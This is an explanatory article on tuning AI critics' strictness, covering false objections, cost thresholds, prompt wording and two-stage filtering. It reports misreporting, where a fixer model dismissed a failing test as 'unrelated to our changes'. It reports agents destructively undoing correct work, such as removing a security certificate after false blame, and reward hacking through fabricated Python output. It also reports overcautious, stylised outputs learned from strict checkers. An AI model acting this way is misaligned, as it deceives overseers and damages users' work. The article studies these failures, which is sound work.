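# How strict AI critics should be: false objections, prompt wording and two-stage filtering

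## What AI critics do and the two ways they err

An AI critic is a language model used to point out faults in a piece of work, such as a program, a proof, a scientific paper or another model's answer. Companies and researchers use critics because models now produce work faster than people can check it. A critic can err by reporting a fault that is not there or by failing to report one that is. Instructions that reduce one kind of error tend to increase the other, and much of the research on critics deals with this tradeoff.

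Take a short Python function. The task was to return the average of a list of scores, or 0 if the list is empty.

```python
def average(scores):
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, len(scores)):
        total += scores[i]
    return total / len(scores)
```

A critic might respond with three objections:

1. The loop starts at index 1, so it leaves out the first score.
2. If the scores are whole numbers, the division in the last line drops the fraction, so 7 / 2 gives 3.
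3. Python's built-in `sum` would replace the loop with a single line.

Each objection is a *finding*, a complaint about one particular place or claim in the work. Finding 1 is a real fault. Finding 2 is a *false positive*, because the fault it describes does not exist. It sounds plausible because division did work that way in Python 2, but current Python gives 3.5. Finding 3 is a *nitpick*, which is true but hardly worth anyone's time. The critic also does not report that the function crashes on an empty list, dividing by zero when it should return 0. An unreported fault like this is a *miss*.

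*Precision* is the share of reported findings that are real faults, here one in three. *Recall* is the share of real faults that the critic reports, here one in two. The nitpick counts against precision here. Counting it as correct would raise precision to two in three, so a precision figure is hard to interpret without knowing how nitpicks were scored. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), the paper that introduced OpenAI's critic CriticGPT, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues had people rate missed bugs, fake problems and nitpicks separately.

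It can be hard to tell an invented fault from a fussy one. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) reviews 50 cases in which a critic objected to mathematical solutions that human annotators had marked correct. The objection was wrong in 41 cases and defensible on a stricter reading in 8. In the remaining case, the annotators had probably made a mistake. In one of the wrong objections, the critic agreed that a sum about lemon trees was correct but still faulted it because "the unit isolation is logically inconsistent". The proportions are rough because only one author reviewed the cases, and the objections all came from one model.

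### From summaries to pull requests

The current line of work starts with *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022). The team, at OpenAI, trained models on human-written critiques of summaries, then gave paid labelers eight model-written critiques with each summary they assessed. Labelers could adopt, edit or ignore each critique, and they found about 50% more flaws with this help. Some summaries contained a subtle flaw planted by the writer, which labelers found 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the critiques.

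The assisted labelers might have been accepting bad objections. To test this, the people who had written the misleading summaries judged the critiques of them. They considered 71% of the assisted labelers' critiques valid, compared with 73% for the unassisted ones, so the extra flaws came with almost no loss of precision. But a person had chosen which suggestions to keep, so the 71% measures the precision of a person and a critic working together. The largest part of the gain was also in minor flaws. Text like this has no answer key either, and labelers comparing two critiques for helpfulness agreed only about 75% of the time.

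Critics still help human raters, and they are also used in training, where a model's judgement of an answer can serve as the reward that a second model learns from. Their most visible use is probably code review. Anthropic runs its reviewer on nearly every pull request (a proposed change to shared code), according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, and OpenAI runs its own on 100% of internal pull requests, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025). Critics are also used in scientific publishing. The machine-learning conference ICLR ran an automated reference checker on its 2026 submissions and rejected papers with confirmed fabricated citations, but it also reported a significant false-positive rate, according to *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026).

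### Verdicts and findings

Some critics list faults, while others only accept or reject the work. Saunders and colleagues treated these as separate tasks. In their "critiqueability" task, the model judges whether an answer has any flaws. In the "critique" task, it describes a flaw, and in the "helpfulness" task, it judges whether a given critique is valid. Their models had to produce a critique even when the answer was perfect, so the critiqueability score could show whether to request a critique and the helpfulness score whether to keep it.

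A correct verdict can rest on a bad reason. A critic that rejected `average` purely because of the division would be right to reject it but would have a precision of zero. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Beyond Accuracy*, where models audited restaurant recommendations, some containing an error that the researchers had planted. In 98% of the correct rejections, the model named the requirement that the recommendation actually violated. Many studies do not make this check. Mazaheri and Mazaheri, for instance, count a flawed solution as detected whenever the model returns the verdict "incorrect", even if it has not located the bad step.

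A model may also be better at judging whether an answer is flawed than at explaining the flaw, or the reverse. On summaries, Saunders and colleagues' models were better at recognizing that an answer was flawed than at describing what was wrong with it. On six-digit addition and multiple-choice reading questions, they were better at describing the flaw.

A *false rejection* is a verdict that a correct piece of work is faulty, whereas a false positive is a single mistaken finding, so the rates of the two can differ greatly. Suppose a critic invents a fault in 1% of sound steps, independently each time, and a pipeline rejects any work with at least one finding. A correct five-step solution then has about a 5% chance of being rejected, and a correct 50-step proof has a chance of 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. For this reason alone, results from short programming exercises carry over badly to long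 proofs and papers.

### Opposite labels for the same mistake

Papers use the same terms for opposite mistakes, so published error rates need careful reading. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger treat a fault as the thing to detect, so their false positive is a valid citation that a checker flags. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, treat correct code as the positive case, so their false negative is a correct program that a model rejects, and their false positive is a buggy program that it accepts. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, likewise define a maths checker's true positive rate as its accuracy on fully correct solutions.

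The convention matters most in the literature on training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the models that score answers during training, cites a verifier with 33.6% false positives on a mathematics test, meaning that it accepted wrong answers. A reader used to code review could easily think it rejected good answers and try to fix it by making it more lenient.

"Conservative" has the same problem. Jin and Chen use it for a model that rejects more code, but in signal detection theory a conservative observer is slow to report anything. Mazaheri and Mazaheri point out this conflict. "Strict" and "lenient" are less likely to be misread.

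Two papers with the same convention may still define a fault differently. For example, they may differ on whether a citation counts as hallucinated if the cited paper is real but the conference is wrong. Kim and colleagues found that this choice changes which checker ranks first.

### Threshold and discrimination

Signal detection theory, which radar engineers developed and psychologists later applied to human observers, separates two reasons why a critic might make fewer mistakes of one kind. Every piece of work gives the critic some evidence of a fault, and the critic objects when that evidence passes a threshold. Flawed work usually gives more evidence than sound work, but the ranges overlap, since a correct proof with an odd step can look worse than a broken one that reads smoothly. *Discrimination* is how far apart flawed and sound work look to the critic. *Strictness* is how little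 evidence the critic needs before it reports a fault, so a strict critic has a low threshold. Strictness is separate from tone, so a polite critic can be very strict.

Both quantities come from two measurable rates. Let H be the share of flawed work that the critic flags and FA the share of sound work that it flags (the false alarms). With z as the function that turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, the usual formulas, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives them, are:

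d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

Here d′ is the distance between the two bell curves in units of their spread, and c is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between them. When flagging counts as the positive response, a negative c means a strict critic.

A critic that flags 90% of flawed answers and 10% of sound ones has a d′ of 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56 and a c of 0. If its threshold is lowered by half a unit, it flags 96% of flawed answers and 22% of sound ones. If the threshold is instead raised by half a unit from the midpoint, the rates are 78% and 4%. In all three cases d′ is 2.56. Plotting H against FA for every possible threshold gives a curve, and the critic's *operating point* is the point on that curve for the threshold it uses. A stricter prompt moves the critic along its curve if it changes only strictness. A better critic has a better curve. With a d′ of 3.5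 and the threshold at the midpoint, it would flag 96% of flawed answers and only 4% of sound ones.

The restaurant study shows why it helps to distinguish weak discrimination from a misplaced threshold. Chen and colleagues held each recommendation and its evidence fixed, and varied only the account of how carefully the recommending model had checked its work. When review excerpts weren't labelled with the restaurant they described, longer accounts raised the false-alarm rate from 39% to 60%, averaged over five models, and accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70. The critics still caught 99% to 100% of the planted errors, and discrimination (d′) showed no decline, going from 2.42 to 2.68, while the threshold (c) went from −0.94 to −1.58. They could tell good recommendations from flawed ones as well as before, but objected more readily. That problem is corrected by changing how much evidence the critic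 demands, whereas weak discrimination requires a more capable model. The study has only 19 tasks, all with the key evidence in plain view, and two of the five models barely shifted.

Mazaheri and Mazaheri found that critics of mathematical solutions became more lenient after auditing and repairing one solution, raising fewer false alarms on the next. A test on sound solutions alone would have counted this as an improvement, so they also ran the critics on flawed ones. For one model, false alarms fell by 6.5 percentage points, but detection of flawed solutions also fell, by 1.2 points. Across 15 combinations of model and prompt wording, the shift in the threshold for objecting (c) was statistically significant in 13, and a change in discrimination (d′) in none. Their test was half as sensitive to changes in d′ as to changes in c, so it could have missed a small gain in discrimination.

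Some settings change more than the threshold, though. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, changes only the threshold. Over 168,000 factual trials with three models, raising the temperature both shifted the threshold and improved discrimination. Determining whether a given prompt moves a critic along its curve or changes the curve requires testing the critic on both sound and flawed work.

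### Why the base rate matters

How often a critic's flags are right depends both on the critic and on the *base rate*, the share of the reviewed work that is faulty. For example, a critic might flag 90% of flawed answers and 10% of sound ones. If 10 out of 100 answers are flawed, it flags 9 of those and 9 of the 90 sound ones, so half of its 18 flags are wrong. If 50 out of 100 are flawed, the same critic flags 45 flawed answers and 5 sound ones, so only a tenth of its 50 flags are wrong.

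As a formula, with b for the base rate:

right flags ÷ wrong flags = [b ÷ (1 − b)] × [H ÷ FA]

The same sum for the other operating points above gives the following.

| Critic | Flawed work flagged | Sound work flagged | Share of flags that are wrong, 10 flawed in 100 | Share of flags that are wrong, 50 flawed in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient threshold | 78% | 4% | 30% | 5% |
| Middle threshold | 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
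| Strict threshold | 96% | 22% | 67% | 18% |
| Better critic, middle threshold | 96% | 4% | 27% | 4% |

When flaws are rare, a stricter critic adds more wrong flags for each extra flaw it catches. If 10 answers in 100 are flawed, moving from the middle threshold to the strict one catches, on average, less than one more flawed answer and adds about ten wrong flags. If 50 in 100 are flawed, it catches three more and adds six wrong flags. Because flaws become rarer as authors improve, a critic's flags also become less reliable, even if the critic itself doesn't change.

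Test sets tend to obscure this, since many of them are about half faulty. In the main test set that Kim and colleagues used to compare citation checkers, 54% of the references are faulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro flags 48% of the faulty references and 5% of the valid ones, so roughly nine in ten of its flags are correct. Kim and colleagues put the share of faulty references at a real conference nearer 2%. At that rate, about 16% of the model's flags would be correct, and it is the best of the independent checkers on this measure. Somebody has to look up every flagged reference, and would find nothing wrong with about five in six.

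## What a false objection costs and where to set the threshold

Looking up six references to catch one faulty one may be a bargain or a waste of time. It depends on how long a look-up takes and how much harm the bad reference would have done. Trębacz and the rest of OpenAI's code-review team put this comparison into an expression in December 2025. They want their reviewer to report the findings that maximize:

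P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

The first term is the chance that the finding is right, multiplied by the benefit of catching the fault. The reader has to check the finding whether it is right or wrong. A wrong finding does further harm, such as causing a needless edit or making the reader trust the critic less.

Call the probability p, the saving S, the verification cost V and the false-alarm cost F. Reporting a finding is worthwhile when

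pS − V − (1 − p)F > 0

which rearranges to

p > (V + F) ÷ (S + F)

Suppose checking a finding takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. If missing the bug would waste an hour of someone's time, the critic should report it when p is above 15/70, or 21%. If missing it would waste 10 minutes, the threshold is 15/20, or 75%. For a 4-minute problem the formula gives 15/14, which is above 1, so the critic should never report it, because even a report that is certain to be right takes 5 minutes to check and saves only 4.

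This is why even a correct nitpick can do harm. If S is smaller than V, the critic should not raise the objection, however likely it is to be correct. Trębacz's example is a typo in a code comment in someone's personal research notebook.

The rule applies to each finding separately, so a critic can have acceptable average precision and still report findings it should have left out. When 10 answers in 100 are flawed, a third of the flags from the strict critic in the table above are right, which exceeds the 21% required if each flaw caught saves an hour. But only about 6% of the flags added by moving from the middle threshold to the strict one are right, so each extra flaw caught would have to save more than four hours to justify the move. If 50 answers in 100 are flawed, about 35% of the added flags are right, and the move is worthwhile if each extra flaw caught saves an hour.

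### Human readers

F is the hardest of the three costs to estimate because much of it is lost trust. Suppose a critic saves a team 20 hours a year, and each false alarm has a 1% chance of making the team switch it off for a year. Each false alarm then loses the team an average of 12 minutes, on top of the time spent checking it. F is higher for a more useful critic because the team loses more by switching it off.

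Trębacz's team makes a similar argument for putting precision first: people bypass a slow or noisy reviewer, and then it protects nobody. The team therefore accepted modestly lower recall in return for developers' trust, and tries to raise recall only where that doesn't make the reviewer less reliable. Readers can also leave a critic switched on but, after enough false alarms, skim its findings and dismiss the true ones too, a habit called alert fatigue.

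Makers of static analysis tools, which search code for likely bugs without running it, met this problem long before language models. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, published in 2018, describes three failed attempts to get Google's engineers to use FindBugs, a Java tool. The first was a dashboard of nightly results, which engineers rarely used. Then, in May 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week on the tool's warnings. They reviewed 3,954, filed bug reports for 44% of them and fixed only 16%. Many of the warnings were true but not important enough to fix. Finally, Google posted the warnings as comments in code review. It stopped in 2011, partly because developers had lost confidence in the tool.

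Google's engineers now count a finding as an "effective false positive" if a developer sees it and takes no positive action. This includes correct findings that developers ignore because they don't understand them, but excludes mistaken findings that prompt a useful edit. For example, about once a week a developer complained that a warning about extra arguments to a text-formatting function was wrong. The warning was right every time, and the complaints stopped when the team rewrote the message, which suggests that a badly explained finding can reduce trust as much as a false one.

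Google allows no effective false positives in checks that stop a program from building, and up to 10% in code-review comments. It switches off an analyzer when the ratio of "Not useful" to "Please fix" clicks passes 10%. The threshold rule also gives build-stopping checks the stricter limit, because a check that wrongly blocks everyone's work has a very large F, and (V + F) ÷ (S + F) approaches 1 as F grows.

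The 10% limit is harder to derive. With a V of 5 minutes and a saving of an hour, demanding 90% precision makes sense only if a false alarm wastes about eight hours. For a finding that saves ten minutes, a false alarm would have to waste only 40 minutes. The 40-minute figure is easier to believe, and many of Google's checks did look for simple patterns or style problems.

S also depends on when the finding arrives. In a survey of Google developers, respondents considered 74% of the issues flagged at compile time to be real problems, but only 21% of those found in code already checked in. By then, testing and review had probably caught most of the serious bugs. The same applies to a critic that runs after a good test suite, because the remaining faults are rarer and often matter less.

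#### Reports to open-source maintainers

Google could switch off a noisy analyzer, but open-source maintainers couldn't stop strangers from sending them AI-written bug reports in 2025 and 2026. In the talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026), founder of the data-transfer tool curl, examines one that named a function that doesn't exist and included a made-up debugger session for a crash that never happened. LWN, a Linux news site, reported that Stenberg had tried making people declare their use of AI, banning them and shaming them in public. None of this stopped the reports, and on 1 February 2026 curl ended its bug bounty, which paid people for finding security flaws.

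By spring the invented reports had almost disappeared, but the workload kept growing. Stenberg's April post *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) puts the number of reports at about double the 2025 rate. About 15–16% were confirmed vulnerabilities, roughly the same share as before AI-written reports, and a larger share than before described real bugs that weren't security flaws. In a later post, *ignore the slop*, Stenberg calls this high-volume, high-quality stream a "much harder" challenge than the invented reports. Each report takes hours or days to assess, and the better ones take longer. Another of his posts describes more than one report arriving per day and a working week that had begun to worry his wife.

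Ignoring F, a confirmation rate of 15% is high enough if a confirmed vulnerability saves more than about seven times the work of checking one report, which seems likely for software with billions of installations. But the maintainers do the checking (V), not the people sending the reports. Stenberg quotes an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315, or about 9 cents for each of its 3,560 findings. Checking them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, or about $36 per finding.

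V also rises when a queue is full. If more reports arrive than a team can read, reading one means leaving another unread, so V has to include the value of the unread report. The threshold should then rise with volume, even if the share of true reports stays the same. Ellis (2026), in *Needle problem?*, describes this happening in security triage, the sorting of incoming reports. AI made reports take almost no effort to send, and the numbers of true and false reports both rose about tenfold. The queues now breaking down were designed never to miss anything.

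Valsorda (2026), a former lead of the Go programming language's security team, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that raw reports have also become less valuable. Maintainers can run the same models themselves, so an outsider who forwards a model's output saves them little work, and the bottleneck is working out which issues are real. Valsorda thinks maintainers no longer need to give such reports special treatment. An outsider can still help by checking the findings first. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

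Other projects may not have seen curl's drop in invented reports. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a Linux Foundation survey in which large projects were the most affected and their maintainers named burnout as their top concern. The accounts may differ partly because some people call anything made with AI "slop", including accurate reports, as *ignore the slop* points out.

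A critic's stated confidence is not reliable enough to use directly in the threshold rule. In May 2026 the curl team received a scan of its code by Anthropic's model Mythos, which listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, the team concluded that one was a low-severity vulnerability, three were false positives and one was an ordinary bug. People who submit reports can also inflate S, and LWN quotes a remark that every report arrives labelled critical.

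The same maintainers are relaxed about AI comments on pull requests. *ignore the slop* describes the wrong ones as "easily dismissed" and says the comments are more often worth acting on. A developer can reject a bad comment on a fresh change in moments, whereas a detailed security report may take a day to refute. V varies at least as much outside code. Someone can check an objection to a citation with a search, but checking an objection to one step of a long proof may require a specialist, who must first understand the earlier steps.

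### Models that revise the work

When a model revises work in response to a critique, F is mainly the damage it does to correct work by acting on false objections. Fatigue from false alarms isn't a factor, as it would be for a person.

In *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), the AI company Imbue tested this with three agents: one wrote code, one reviewed it and a "fixer" acted on the comments. The reviewer raised issues on eight of the 15 tasks where the original code already passed every test. Six were requests for more tests, and two concerned logic errors or possible runtime failures. After the fixer responded, the code for one task was worse. One case in 15 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 30%.

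Imbue considers the reviewer's comments legitimate, so the experiment shows that even valid comments can lead to damage. In one case Claude Opus had correctly repaired how a web browser reads colours, and the reviewer asked for regression tests. Claude Sonnet, a weaker model acting as the fixer, added the tests but also rewrote the rounding code. An existing test then failed. Sonnet recorded the failure as "unrelated to our changes" and submitted the code.

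Imbue calls this overreach, and found that longer comments led to more of it. On another task, the code passed 16 of 17 tests and the reviewer raised a memory leak, a typo and some dead code. Given a summary of the comments, Sonnet changed four lines and the code still passed 16 tests. Given the full comments, it changed 113 lines across eight files and the code passed only 8. Over 16 tasks, Sonnet changed an average of 46 lines with full comments and 19 with summaries, while Opus averaged 11 and 9. The detail that helps a person check a finding seems to give a weaker fixer enough material to come up with its own redesign.

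The original prompt told the fixer to fix the issues identified, while softer versions let it skip any it wasn't confident about. All the softer versions reduced Sonnet's overreach and eliminated its catastrophic regressions, but Opus was largely unaffected. Review could also improve the code. On one task, the original code passed 22 of 23 tests, and every fixer Imbue tried brought it to 23. Across the wider experiment, however, the average score did not change significantly.

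OpenAI's expression has no term for damage done while acting on a true finding. One way to add it is to include the expected damage from a repair, R, which applies whether or not the finding is right:

p > (V + R + F) ÷ (S + F)

If acting on a finding has a 5% chance of breaking something that takes two hours to fix, R is 6 minutes. With V and F unchanged, the threshold for a finding that saves an hour rises from 21% to 30%. A finding that saves ten minutes is no longer worth acting on at all.

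#### When review makes good drafts worse

A larger experiment shows how much depends on the quality of the draft. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 wrote and reviewed solutions to 116 programming-contest problems. The reviewer couldn't run the code.

| Writer | Reviewer | Failing drafts fixed | Passing drafts broken | Pass rate before review | Pass rate after review |
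|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 71.6% | 89.7% |
| Codex | Codex | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 71.6% | 84.5% |
| Claude | Codex | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% | 91.4% |

Part of the difference comes from the base rate of faulty drafts. When Codex reviewed its own drafts, it fixed 64% of the failing ones and broke 7% of the passing ones. If it had done equally well on Claude's drafts, it would have fixed about six and broken about eight. At those rates, review fixes more drafts than it breaks only when more than about 10% are faulty, and 9% of Claude's were. Codex actually did worse on Claude's drafts, fixing 30% of the failing ones and breaking 12% of the passing ones. Xiang and colleagues suggest that Claude had already caught most of the errors a reader could find without running the code.

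The design may also have encouraged damage, because the reviewer always had to return a complete program and never decided separately whether to intervene. In the cases Xiang and colleagues read, helpful reviews tended to fix one detail, while harmful ones tended to replace a working approach with a new one. The researchers did not count how often each happened. A critic that only listed its findings might have broken fewer of Claude's drafts.

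#### Agents told that correct work is wrong

In both experiments, the draft might have had a real flaw. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested agents on objections that were always false. In each of the benchmark's 365 tasks, an agent has correct work, its own or someone else's, and then receives a message blaming that work for a later problem. In one task, an infrastructure lead blames a website's security certificate for an error. GPT-5.6-Sol acknowledged that the site needed a certificate for secure connections and that there was no replacement, then removed the existing one anyway.

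Across 14 models, the share of runs in which the agent damaged correct work ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60% for MiniMax-M2.7. Understanding the evidence only partly prevented this. After citing the evidence in favour of the existing work, Sonnet 5 still damaged that work 8% of the time, and MiniMax-M2.7 did so 19% of the time. The models also used the evidence less when defending work they had just finished and verified themselves than when defending inherited work.

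Mao and colleagues then tested safeguards on two of the models. Without any, the agents caused damage in 42% of runs. The rate fell to 13% with a written rule requiring new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work, and to 11% with a gate that blocked irreversible actions when the agent appeared to be giving in. Every accusation was false, so the experiment can't show how many true objections the same safeguards would have led the agents to reject.

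These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary code review. Mao and colleagues deliberately kept the deciding facts from the agent, whereas a model revising code can often run it and see whether the alleged bug occurs. An objection to an essay's argument or an experiment's interpretation is closer to their setup, because there may be no quick test to settle it and no failing test afterwards to show that the revision made things worse.

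### Training signals

When a critic's verdict serves as a training reward, no human has to read it, so V is close to zero. One mistaken rejection among thousands of answers also does little harm. If V is 0, F is 1 minute and S is 60 minutes, the threshold is below 2%.

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI therefore treat training and deployment differently. In training, they prioritise catching as many mistakes as possible and accept over-sensitive checks. Those checks can also use extra information about the task, which removes the need to guess what the developer wanted. A deployed reviewer must handle incomplete specifications and changing conventions, and it needs to keep its users' trust. The team thinks that using one verifier for both jobs risks failure in both.

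Experiments on faulty reward checkers mostly support this. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic with deliberately flawed checkers. One checker rejected correct answers written in a common mathematical format. The models stopped using the format and eventually did about as well as with an accurate checker. Wrongly accepting answers did far more damage. When the checker accepted anything containing the word "python", a model learned to write Python-like code and make up the output. Its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker, according to *Checking the Checkers*.

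The advantage is smaller when the errors are random and a model can't learn to trigger or avoid them. *Checking the Checkers* cites a code-generation experiment in which the rates of wrongful rejection and wrongful acceptance added up to 70%. Models scored 16.0 when most of the errors were rejections and 14.6 when most were acceptances. Both scores were well below the 20.8 that models reached with an accurate checker.

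Wrongful rejections can also lower final accuracy. In another study covered by *Checking the Checkers*, correcting them raised it from 51.8% to 54.5%. They may also be more common on hard problems, where they do the most harm. One verifier that worked without an answer key rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% to the easiest.

Common training methods make this worse because they compare several answers to the same problem, and the model learns nothing from the comparison if all the answers get the same reward. Suppose a model solves a hard problem one time in ten and gets eight attempts. With an accurate checker, at least one attempt is rewarded 57% of the time. If the checker rejects half of the correct answers, that falls to 34%. An over-sensitive checker can therefore remove much of the training signal from the problems the model most needs to learn.

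The other risk is that the model learns to avoid the checker's objections without improving its answers. Trębacz's team warns that a generator trained too hard against such a reward may become "overly cautious or stylised" in ways that frustrate users. They give no measurements, but the arithmetic experiment shows how it could happen. Those models learned to avoid a format that triggered rejections, which did no harm because a sum is equally correct in any format. But if a checker objected to concise code or plainly worded claims, a model could learn to add needless safeguards and qualifications. Style is part of an essay's quality, so this kind of adaptation would make an essay worse.

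### Precision or recall

In *Rising Tolerance For Static Analysis False Positives?*, O'Callahan (2017) observes that communities of programmers put up with high false-positive rates, at least in some domains. When he was a graduate student, developers of static analysis tools took it for granted that users would abandon a noisy tool. He cites a description of a very expensive tool that flags non-bugs at random but is still worth having for the bugs it catches.

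Security gives the clearest argument for recall. Ignoring real vulnerabilities because an AI found them leaves users vulnerable, as *ignore the slop* argues. Trębacz and colleagues prefer precision, but they worry that teams will treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. A critic that is cautious about raising objections produces more clean reviews, and the people who rely on them may check less carefully themselves.

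Much of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about how much harm a critic's mistakes do. The table applies the threshold rule to four kinds of finding. It counts a false alarm as a loss of ten minutes, or an hour if trust is more fragile. All the loss figures are illustrative.

| Finding | Saving (S) | Verification (V) | Threshold if F is 10 minutes | Threshold if F is 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
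| Small clean-up | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 75% | 93% |
| Ordinary bug | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 21% | 54% |
| Security flaw, quick to check | 16 hours | 5 minutes | 1.5% | 6% |
| Security flaw, slow to check | 16 hours | 2 hours | 13% | 18% |

For ordinary bugs, the right threshold depends heavily on how much trust developers lose after a false alarm. OpenAI's team assumes they lose a lot, which is reasonable for a tool that comments on everyday pull requests and that developers can ignore. Trust matters much less for a serious security flaw. Even with the higher F, a critic should report a suspected flaw when the suspicion is probably wrong, if somebody has time to check it.

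For serious flaws, verification time makes the bigger difference. Reducing it from two hours to five minutes lowers the threshold from 13% to 1.5% when F is ten minutes. A critic that supplies a working demonstration of the flaw can therefore reasonably report many more suspected flaws. *ignore the slop* notes that AI-written reports now often include such a demonstration.

A single reviewer may need several of these thresholds, because the same pull request can contain a possible security hole and a clumsy variable name. A missed bug also does more harm in some projects than in others, which is one reason OpenAI's team lets users adjust the balance with written guidelines.

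## How the wording of a prompt changes strictness

Trębacz's team tested how much written guidelines can change the strictness of OpenAI's code reviewer, using guidelines that ranged from "only output the most critical and certain breaking issues" to "share as many ...". As the guidelines asked for more findings, recall rose and precision fell. Changing the model shifted the whole precision-recall curve. GPT-5.1-Codex had both higher precision and higher recall than GPT-5 with special scaffolding and access to the repository.

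The first of those guidelines sets two thresholds. "Critical" sets how serious a fault must be to be reported, and "certain" sets how strong the evidence must be. Only the second changes strictness. A severity threshold removes nitpicks but lets through an invented security hole, because it sounds as critical as a real one, while a certainty threshold removes doubtful findings but keeps trivial ones that are plainly true. Teams that complain of noise may need either threshold, depending on whether the noise consists of trivial findings or doubtful ones.

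### Reporting bars

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* warns that code-review prompts tuned on earlier models can produce lower recall with Opus 4.8. The newer model had higher precision and recall than its predecessors in Anthropic's internal tests, but it may follow instructions such as "only report high-severity issues", "be conservative" or "don't nitpick" more faithfully than they did. It may investigate the code just as thoroughly and identify the bugs, then leave out those it judges to be below the bar. Precision typically rises as a result, but measured recall can fall.

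Suppose a test set has 50 serious bugs and 50 minor ones. An older model finds 30 of each kind and reports them all, despite an instruction not to nitpick, so its recall is 60%. A newer model finds 40 of each kind but obeys the instruction and reports only the serious ones. Its measured recall is 40%, although it catches 80% of the serious bugs and the older model caught only 60%. Recall appears to fall because the test set counts minor bugs that the prompt told the model to omit.

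"Be conservative" is as ambiguous in a prompt as it is in research papers. It can mean leaving out doubtful findings or withholding approval. Anthropic's account suggests that Opus 4.8 takes it the first way.

Anthropic mainly advises asking for every finding and filtering afterwards. If a critic has to find and filter in one pass, Anthropic recommends setting a concrete bar instead of using words like "important". Its example prompt asks for any bug that could cause "incorrect behavior, a test failure, or a misleading result", and lets the model omit only pure style or naming issues. Developers may also need to state what the bar applies to, because Opus 4.8 doesn't apply an instruction about one item to others on its own.

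OpenAI found some evidence that concrete instructions help when it tested its code reviewer on known violations of repository rules and on safe counterexamples. Reviewers given the rules recovered 98% of the required findings, compared with 58.3% for a baseline. Some of this gain probably comes from the added information rather than the wording, since a reviewer can hardly enforce a local convention it hasn't been told about.

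Guidance for later models mostly agrees. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* repeats the warning about "only report high-severity issues" and "be conservative", and again recommends reporting everything and filtering in a separate pass. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, advises developers more generally to assume that advice naming a model was measured on that model, and to retest it before using it on another.

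### Harsh reviewers and strict rules

"You are a ruthless reviewer" sets a tone but doesn't specify how much evidence justifies an objection. "Reject the answer if any step lacks a justification" sets a standard for objecting, and it can be worded politely. Experiments on personas often don't separate tone from the standard for objecting.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, tested small language models as judges of answers to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions. They gave the best judges six different personas, including a strict one and a lenient one, and accuracy varied by no more than 0.55%. This is only weak evidence that personas are harmless. The judges could see a reference answer, so few cases were borderline. Accuracy can also stay the same when a judge makes more errors of one kind and fewer of the other. A critic of a new proof has no reference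 answer, so a persona could affect its judgments more.

Changing the rule itself has a large effect. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) compares strict and lenient versions of a safety rubric across four models. Switching from the strict version to the lenient one changed between 32% and 70.5% of verdicts, and at least 99% of the changes were from unsafe to safe. Ambiguous items changed more often than clear ones, by 3 to 20 percentage points, as one would expect if they were closer to the threshold. But at least 30% of the clear items changed too, so the two rubrics may have differed in what they counted as unsafe as well as in how much evidence they required.

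Prompts can also make a judge stricter without mentioning strictness. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 judge designs and found that longer, more detailed prompts reduced the leniency rate from 81.3% to 52.4%. Leniency fell for nine of the ten models, and the effect was largest for answers that nearly agreed with the correct one. Every design's accuracy was between 92.7% and 98.3%, so a developer who adds clarifications to a prompt and checks only accuracy could easily miss the change.

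Telling an AI judge what is at stake can make it more lenient. *Context Over Content* (2026) told judges of harmful content what their verdicts would lead to, such as a model's deployment, and the verdicts became more lenient in 58 of 72 comparisons. When verdicts on the more ambiguous responses became more lenient, the share marked unsafe fell by about 17% of its original level on average. A warning that "this review decides whether we ship" might therefore make a critic less strict, though the experiment didn't test reviews of code or proofs.

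Emphatic wording can have too strong an effect, for the same reason that reporting bars can. Anthropic advises developers using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 to replace instructions like "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." with a plain request, because wording that got earlier models to use tools often enough can make these models use them too often. The advice is about tool use, not criticism, but a review prompt that demands in capitals that the critic miss nothing may similarly make it object too often.

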